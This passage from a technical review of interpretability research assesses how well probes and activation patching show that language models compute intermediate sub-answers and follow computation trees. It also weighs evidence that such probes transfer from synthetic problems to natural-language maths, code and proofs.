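The swap gives the first problem the second problem's value and leaves the rest of its state unchanged. Shalev Merin first removes from *U* any directions that carry copied inputs, since otherwise the swap could change the answer by changing an input. The effect must exceed that of swapping a random subspace by at least 10 percentage points. Swapping the whole state checks that the position matters.

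A two-step recall task showed that the test can distinguish between information a probe can read and information the model uses. Qwen2.5-7B was given the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which requires the country as a bridge entity that the model never writes. At the city's last token, replacing the country's directions changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs. At the prompt's last token, a simple probe could read the country 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 onwards, but the same replacement never changed the answer. Replacing the whole state at that token also had almost no effect up to layer 20. A probe there would have found the right intermediate value where the model was not using it.

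In small transformers trained from scratch, the operation swap gave a positive result wherever the value was present, including at positions that had no effect on the answer. The swap therefore does not test whether the model uses the value.

### When a model computes its sub-answers

Shalev Merin applied the protocol to a claim by Kudo and colleagues that language models compute sub-answers while writing out their reasoning, not while reading the problem. For `A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?`, the sub-answer is the value of `B`. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as computed once accuracy passed 90 per cent. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing its reasoning, the best probes predicted the sub-answer correctly 50.5 per cent of the time and the final answer 17.9 per cent of the time. During the reasoning, both figures rose to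 at least 97 per cent. Results were similar in eight other models. Patching also supported the claim, because changing the model's internal states in the written reasoning altered the answer far more often than changing them in the problem.

The low scores are poor evidence that the sub-answer was absent. In Shalev Merin's replication, the same kind of probe correctly identified one of the two digits in the sub-answer's equation only 59 per cent of the time at the end of the prompt, although a test using minimal pairs identified it perfectly. That digit would count as missing under the 90 per cent rule.

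Other weak tests suggested that the model had the sub-answer early. The probe in the replication read it 64 per cent of the time before the reasoning began, and the states combined the two digits well beyond the copy ceiling. In a format where the model wrote only the two results, replacing the sub-answer's directions in the problem changed the sub-answer it wrote in 30 per cent of pairs. This fell to 2 per cent when the copied digit was removed from those directions, so most of the effect came from the copy. The operation swap was inconclusive. The protocol therefore doesn't settle whether the model already holds the sub-answer when it writes out its reasoning.

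The evidence is better when the model answers directly. For example, two problems can have the same answer but different sub-answers: one computes 3 + 1 = 4 and then 2 + 4 = 6, and the other computes 3 + 3 = 6 and then 0 + 6 = 6. If we give the first problem the second one's sub-answer, the result should be 2 + 6 = 8, not 6. Shalev Merin replaced the whole state, at every layer, in all five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. Replacing the state at the digit that differed produced it in 88 to 90 per cent. The model was apparently not carrying the sub-answer forward by itself.

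Pairs with equal answers cannot show whether the model carries a finished answer forward, so Shalev Merin also used pairs with different answers. The same replacement then gave the other problem's answer in about 8 per cent of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. That rate was above zero but below the 10 per cent threshold. For direct answers, the results fit Kudo and colleagues' view of the sub-answer but allow for a weak early trace of something that depends on the sub-answer. The results cover one model and single-digit problems that it answered correctly.

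### What a failed match shows

A probe may fail to recover the gold tree because the network does not follow any valid computation tree, because it follows a valid tree other than the gold one, or because the probe is too weak or reads the wrong part of the network.

It makes sense to test the probe first, since this usually takes the least work. The probe should find something that is certainly present at the same position, such as a copied digit. It should also succeed on a network whose method is known, such as Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT. If the probe reads only attention, these checks are not enough, because another network may handle the same structure with attention that is spread evenly.

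The next check is to probe for rival trees. If Lepori and colleagues had taken (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) as the gold tree, their probes would have found neither of its intermediate values, even though the network was computing *a*² and *b*² and getting the right answer. That failure would have been evidence only against that tree.

Of these explanations, the hardest to establish is that the value is absent. Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing cannot yet show that a real-world network does not perform a computation. Replacing whole states gives better evidence because it does not depend on finding the right directions. But the replacement has to cover every position that could carry the value, and the same replacement at an input has to change the answer. Even then, a null result in equal-answer pairs rules out only a value that the network carries separately. The network may have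 merged the value with another input, as Chang and colleagues found, or computed the answer directly.

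## Whether the probes carry over to natural language

A probe that passes every check on brackets, lookup tables and generated proofs may still fail on ordinary text. The claim that it "transfers" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method carries over: a refitted probe recovers structure from natural text | Labelled natural text, and scores well above those of text-only and untrained baselines |
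| The probe carries over: a frozen probe works on natural text | Weights, layer and thresholds fixed on the artificial problems, and a score above a baseline fitted to the new text |
| The conclusion carries over: the network also follows a tree when it reasons in natural language | A causal test on natural text, such as swapping an intermediate value and checking whether the answer follows |

A network could follow the same computation tree on synthetic tasks and natural language but store the values in different directions. A frozen probe, which is fitted on the synthetic tasks and applied unchanged, would then fail even though the conclusion about the tree held. A frozen probe could also succeed by reading values that the network never uses. Refitting the probe requires labels for the new text, so only a frozen probe could help with text that nobody has labelled.

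### Solutions in place of gold trees

GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems in everyday English, includes worked solutions but no computation trees. In one problem, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, Ernesto is 11 now, and the question is how old Jayden is now. The worked solution adds 11 + 3 = 14, halves it to get 7 and subtracts 3 to get 4. But (11 − 3) / 2 is also 4, and this formula works for any ages and any number of years. A network that used it would compute 8 but not 14 or 7.

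Zhong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini turn GSM8K's solutions into reasoning graphs, then reviewed and filtered the results. Their instructions include Jayden's problem as an example. In its graph, the statement that Ernesto will be 14 follows only from the statement that he is 11 now, although it also depends on the number of years. The instructions also forbid nodes for unit conversions and common-sense facts that the text does not state. If a problem turns a daily wage into a weekly one, the graph has no node for the seven days in a week.

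A reasoning graph produced by another model describes that model's interpretation of one solution. Human annotation does not solve this, since EntailmentBank's annotators also supplied a single tree for each question. iGSM has exact graphs for its school-maths stories only because a program generates the stories.

### Refitted probes on maths and code

Zhong and colleagues kept only the GSM8K graphs in which the longest path to the answer has at least five steps, which excludes Jayden's problem. On Qwen3-14B, the scores for levels, distances and edges were generally higher than on ProofWriter, but they again rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined.

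The baselines given only a node's sentence or its word counts were slightly stronger too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that GSM8K's statements are easier to tell apart because nobody designed them to look alike. A sentence containing "in total", for instance, probably belongs near the end of a solution. The higher scores therefore don't show that the network represents the structure of maths problems more clearly. The refitted probes still beat these baselines, but an untrained network given the full problem would be a stricter comparison. A probe can separate results from given facts by detecting which numbers are new, since 14, 7 and 4 do not occur in Jayden's question.

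Zhong and colleagues carried their method over from ProofWriter to GSM8K, which they call an out-of-domain test, but they report no test of the ProofWriter probes applied unchanged. For statements appended during generation, they even trained separate probes for each number of tokens the model had written.

Their third dataset, TACO, consists of programming problems with reference solutions in Python. After filtering, 170 problems remained for training, 30 for development and 60 for testing. The dependence graphs described earlier come from these solutions and include statements inside loops and the steps of any helper functions. The F1 of the recovered graphs predicted later accuracy less reliably than on ProofWriter, but ranking the Qwen3-4B versions by F1 still gave their final order.

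TACO accepts any program that passes its tests, so the model may write a different algorithm from the one in the gold graph. To find the smallest number in a list, the reference solution might sort the list and take the first item, while the model's program might keep the smallest number seen so far. A probe that read the model's plan perfectly would then score badly. Comparing the hidden states with a graph of the model's own program would be fairer.

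#### H-Probes on written reasoning

Dawes and colleagues used the models' own steps. They collected about 400 written GSM8K solutions from each of two 14-billion-parameter models and asked a language model which earlier steps each step depends on. They averaged the hidden states over each step and refitted their probes for the distance between two steps and for a step's level in the dependency graph.

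| | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation, distance | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Best correlation, level | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy lost after removing a random subspace | 2.75 points | 6.23 points |
| After removing the distance subspace | 5.49 points | 33.77 points |
| After removing the level direction | 3.02 points | 18.36 points |
| After removing both | 4.40 points | 39.02 points |

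The correlations come from problems the models solved and exceed those for shuffled labels, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in distance. The level scores are higher, but a step's position in the text could explain them, since later steps tend to have higher levels. The chat model's solutions were shorter, and more of their steps depended on the one just before, so position and level should match more closely there. This is consistent with its slightly higher level score. Comparison with a probe that receives only each step's position would show how much the hidden states add.

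The ablations covered only problems that the models had originally solved. The reasoning model's losses work out to 20 of 364 problems when the distance subspace was removed and 10 when the random one was removed. That difference is small, and removing both sets of directions did less damage than removing the distance subspace alone. The chat model's losses are too large to dismiss in this way. Dawes and colleagues attribute them to a more fragile computation rather than a clearer representation of the graph, because the random ablation also did more damage to that model and its distance probe was no better.

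They also refitted the probes on 500 questions about leaves and common ancestors in trees, taken from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical tasks. At the best layer, the correlation was 0.91 for a node's distance from the root and 0.37 for the distance between two nodes. HiBench supplies the trees, so these labels are much more reliable than GSM8K's, but the questions are much closer to the artificial tasks.

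The model answered only 2 of 83 test questions about leaves correctly, too few for an ablation to be informative. It answered 33 of 82 questions about common ancestors correctly. After the team removed the probes' subspace, it kept 17 of those correct answers and gained 16 new ones, for the same total. When the team removed a random subspace instead, it kept 24 and gained 11. The probes' subspace therefore affects which questions the model gets right, but there is no sign that the model's overall accuracy depends on it.

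Refitted probes do recover some information from natural text, but it is less clear how closely that information relates to reasoning. Hou and colleagues' results on ARC are a reason for caution, because MechanisticProbe identified the useful statements almost perfectly for a model that often answered incorrectly.

### A frozen test with exact labels

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested frozen probes in both directions between artificial and natural data. Their target was the number of tokens that a model still has to write. If a response has *T* tokens, the label after token *t* is

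*rₜ* = *T* − *t*.

The number of tokens remaining at each point in a finished response can be counted exactly, whatever the topic. A linear probe predicted this number from the hidden states of all layers. Two datasets were artificial, with prompts to count up to or down from a number, and five contained natural-language questions. The baseline always guessed the median number of remaining tokens in the test dataset, so it used information about that dataset that a frozen probe did not have.

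The table gives the average error in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and OpenThoughts contains problems that require long reasoning.

| Trained on | Counting up | Counting down | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OpenThoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline* | *118* | *118* | *70* | *172* | *188* |
| Counting up | 35 | 99 | 101 | 229 | 280 |
| Counting down | 184 | 4 | 88 | 236 | 279 |
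| GSM8K | 131 | 150 | 39 | 164 | 200 |
| MMLU-Pro | 105 | 119 | 64 | 122 | 147 |
| OpenThoughts | 100 | 101 | 108 | 133 | 137 |

Across three models, probes trained on counting did not beat the baseline in any of 22 tests on natural language. Probes trained on natural language beat it in 10 of 18 tests on counting and in 19 of 26 tests on other natural-language datasets. These tests are not independent, because each probe was used in several. On GSM8K, a probe trained on that dataset had an error of 39 tokens, compared with a baseline of 70, while the same type of probe trained on counting down and applied without refitting had an error of 88.

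Merzouk and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how narrow the artificial data are. In the counting tasks, one feature of the prompt determines the length, so a probe can predict length from any direction that correlates with that feature. Probes trained on counting down fail on counting up, which fits this explanation. When a model counts down, the number it has just written shows how much is left, but when it counts up, that number shows how much it has already done. A probe that reads the current number would be nearly perfect on counting down and badly wrong on counting up.

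The amount of training data is a less likely explanation. OpenThoughts supplied only about 500 finished responses for training, compared with 301 for each counting task, and its probe beat the baseline on both counting tasks. Natural wording alone is not enough, since the GSM8K probe failed on both. Variety in the training problems seems to matter more than whether a person wrote them.

This result applies to computation trees only by analogy. Remaining length is a single number about future output, whereas a tree relates many results to one another. The error measure is also stricter than the usual scores for trees. A frozen probe that always predicted 300 tokens too many would fail every test, but one that shifted every height by the same amount would still get a perfect rank correlation. A tree generator can also produce far more varied problems than a prompt to count to *n*. The result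 is a good reason to test frozen probes and to train them on several kinds of artificial problem, but not a reason to expect a tree probe to fail.

### Frozen probes across 25 tasks

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives a more encouraging result. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into a run that answers directly. The 25 tasks include bracketed arithmetic, Boolean expressions, school maths, logic puzzles and film recommendations. The researchers trained a probe on each task and applied it unchanged to the other 24, which gives 600 pairs of tasks per model.

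| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on the probe's own task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| On a different task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| On a task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Pairs above chance (0.5) | 587 of 600 | 587 of 600 |

The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Control probes that could learn only how often each position in the chain succeeds scored 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks, so position does not explain the transfer. Some of the signal in the states is therefore common to very different problems, though much of it is specific to each task.

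Probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to other types of reasoning. For Llama, they scored between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for transfer among the other types. Transfer between arithmetic tasks was better. A probe trained on nested arithmetic may therefore have a fair chance of working on maths word problems, but a much poorer chance on legal or scientific arguments.

The probe also predicts only a yes-or-no label, not a tree, and a state can produce the right answer because it holds an intermediate value, the finished answer or something else. The study's interventions also suggest caution about directions shared across questions. Pointing the model's state along a direction built from the successful and failed states of the same question raised Llama's average accuracy from 46 to 85 per cent, but averaging these directions over a task left it at 46 per cent. The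 researchers used the correct answers to sort the states, so the directions for single questions may partly encode the answers.

### A perfect score from dataset identity

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined what can go wrong when each type of reasoning comes from a different dataset in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They took 250 problems each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning every time. A probe for the dataset was also right every time, because each type of reasoning came from a single dataset and the two sets of labels were therefore equivalent.

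To find out which one the probe was detecting, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder was right about 33.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion does not follow, because the correction guaranteed the result. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 10 or 12 for deduction, 2 or 4 for induction, and 5 or 7 for abduction. The best prediction from the dataset alone is the average for each group, which is 11, 3 and 6. Subtracting these averages leaves −1 or 1 in every group, so no linear probe can tell the groups apart. The same would happen even if the model used a completely different circuit for each type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues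 acknowledge that the correction may remove genuine signal, and suggest correcting only for the number of options and the length.

Their other tests are more informative but limited. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, the closest description matched the intended type 42.5 per cent of the time, so the model may reason in much the same way for all three types. Steering the model towards another type corrected 40 per cent of wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for random directions, but the test used at most 15 problems.

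The experiment shows that a perfect score can be uninterpretable if wording and label always change together. Tree probes largely avoid this confound when they are scored on the order of nodes within each problem. But if every training problem uses the same notation, a frozen probe may still depend on features of that notation that are missing from prose.

### Reasons for and against expecting transfer

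The most direct argument for transfer is that a network may use the same mechanisms for both kinds of problem. Training experiments give this some support:

- *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on generated logic problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Average accuracy on real-world benchmarks rose from 49.39 per cent by between 2.32 and 6.33 points, and it rose most when the problems used a richer logic. Rewards that ignored correctness did not reproduce the gains.
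- *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on invented facts in fixed templates and found improvements on real questions that combine several facts. The two sets had no facts in common, so memorised facts cannot explain the improvement.
- *ProtoReasoning* (2025) compared training on the same puzzles in Prolog, a logic programming language, and in natural language. The two led to comparable performance.

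These results concern behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about probes. Training may have taught the models a general habit, such as checking each written step, without teaching them to represent symbols and prose in the same way internally. Training also changes the network, whereas a frozen probe has to work on the network as it is.

Similar layer patterns are weaker evidence that probes carry over, because two probes can peak at the same layer and still use unrelated directions. Reasoning graphs were easiest to read in the middle layers on both ProofWriter and GSM8K, but many properties develop there. For example, Merzouk and colleagues found that most of the improvement in reading the remaining length in Qwen3-4B came in the middle third of the network.

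Probes may fail to transfer to natural language because their training data are too narrow, as in the counting tasks. Differences in wording add to the problem, because a story has no closing brackets to mark where a probe should read a value. Natural text also involves both inference and recall, so a model may skip steps of the gold tree whose conclusions it has memorized.

The layer patterns and training gains reported so far make partial transfer plausible, especially between arithmetic in symbols and arithmetic in words. They aren't enough reason to trust a frozen tree probe's output on unlabeled text.

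### The same trees in symbols and prose

A decisive experiment would keep the trees the same and change only the wording. The following problems use the same four numbers in the same order:

| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | `(4 + 3) * (5 - 2)` | `4 + 3 * (5 - 2)` |
| Prose | A baker fills 4 white boxes and 3 brown ones. Each should hold 5 rolls, but 2 are missing from each. How many rolls does she pack? | A baker packs 4 loose rolls and fills 3 boxes. Each box should hold 5 rolls, but 2 are missing from each. How many rolls does she pack? |
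| Intermediate values | 7 and 3 | 3 and 9 |
| Answer | 21 | 13 |

The two stories are almost identical, yet the 4 and the 3 belong together only in the first. A probe that relied on the position of the numbers would draw the same tree for both. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Generate many trees with different shapes, and write each in several notations, including separate definitions in shuffled order.
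2. Have several people turn each tree into prose, with different topics, sentence orders and irrelevant details. Check that other readers recover the same calculation.
3. Keep the problems that the network solves in both forms, including after changes to the numbers.
4. Train the probe on symbols alone, choose its layer and thresholds there, and freeze it.
5. Apply it to the prose, and compare it with a probe refitted on prose and with the usual baselines.
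6. Swap intermediate values between the symbolic and prose versions, and see whether the answers follow.

If *F* is the frozen probe's score on prose, *R* the refitted probe's score and *B* the best baseline, the share of the readable structure that carries over is

(*F* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*).

With scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50, the share is two thirds. The measure makes sense only if *R* is clearly above *B*. If it isn't, either the network does not follow the tree in prose or the probe cannot detect that it does, and testing the frozen probe adds no information. Comparing a probe trained on one notation with a probe trained on several would also test whether variety helps, as the length study suggests.

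For the swap, suppose we replace the 7 in the network's run on the first story with the 9 from a run on `(2 + 7) * (5 - 2)`. If the network uses the sum and stores it the same way for stories and expressions, the answer should change from 21 to 9 × 3 = 27. We would first have to remove any directions that carry copies of the input digits, as Shalev Merin did, because changing the inputs to 2 and 7 would also give 27. The network may instead compute 4 × 3 = 12 and 3 × 3 = 9 and add them, in which case it never computes a 7. We would need a separate probe and swap to test for that tree.

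No published experiment appears to combine all of these elements. The closest is by Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*. For problems from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, they gave a frozen model the same proof once in English and once in logical symbols. They averaged the hidden states over each proof, which gave a matrix *X* for the English proofs and a matrix *Y* for the symbolic ones, with one row per problem. They then looked for directions *a* and *b* that maximise

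correlation(*Xa*, *Yb*),

and kept the 32 best pairs. The English-side directions define a subspace, with projection *P*. While the model wrote its reasoning, they strengthened the part of each hidden state *h* that lies in this subspace:

*h* + λ‖*h*‖ × *Ph* / ‖*Ph*‖,

where λ sets the strength. This raised accuracy for all five models on all four benchmarks, by between 1.6 and 11 points. Fang and colleagues also report that the learned subspace generalises well to reasoning problems from outside its own dataset.

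These results make it more plausible that symbols and prose share a common code, but they do not show that this code contains a tree. The two versions of a proof share names, predicates and length as well as structure, and any of these could produce the correlation. Fang and colleagues find that the subspace holds information about meaning as well as logic. Averaging over the whole proof leaves one vector per problem, with no separate vectors for the steps that a tree would connect.

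| Study | Same problems in symbols and prose | Probes for a tree or graph | Frozen on new kinds of text | Intervention on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No, only on ProofWriter |
| Dawes and colleagues | No | Yes | No, only on deeper trees | Yes |
| Merzouk and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Much of the material for the missing experiment already exists. Fang and colleagues' proofs come in paired symbolic and English versions with gold steps, so a researcher could keep one vector per statement, train Zhong and colleagues' probes on the symbolic versions and apply them unchanged to the English ones. PrOntoQA's proofs are single chains, so ProofWriter would be the better source of branching proofs, but people would still have to rewrite its templated English as varied prose.
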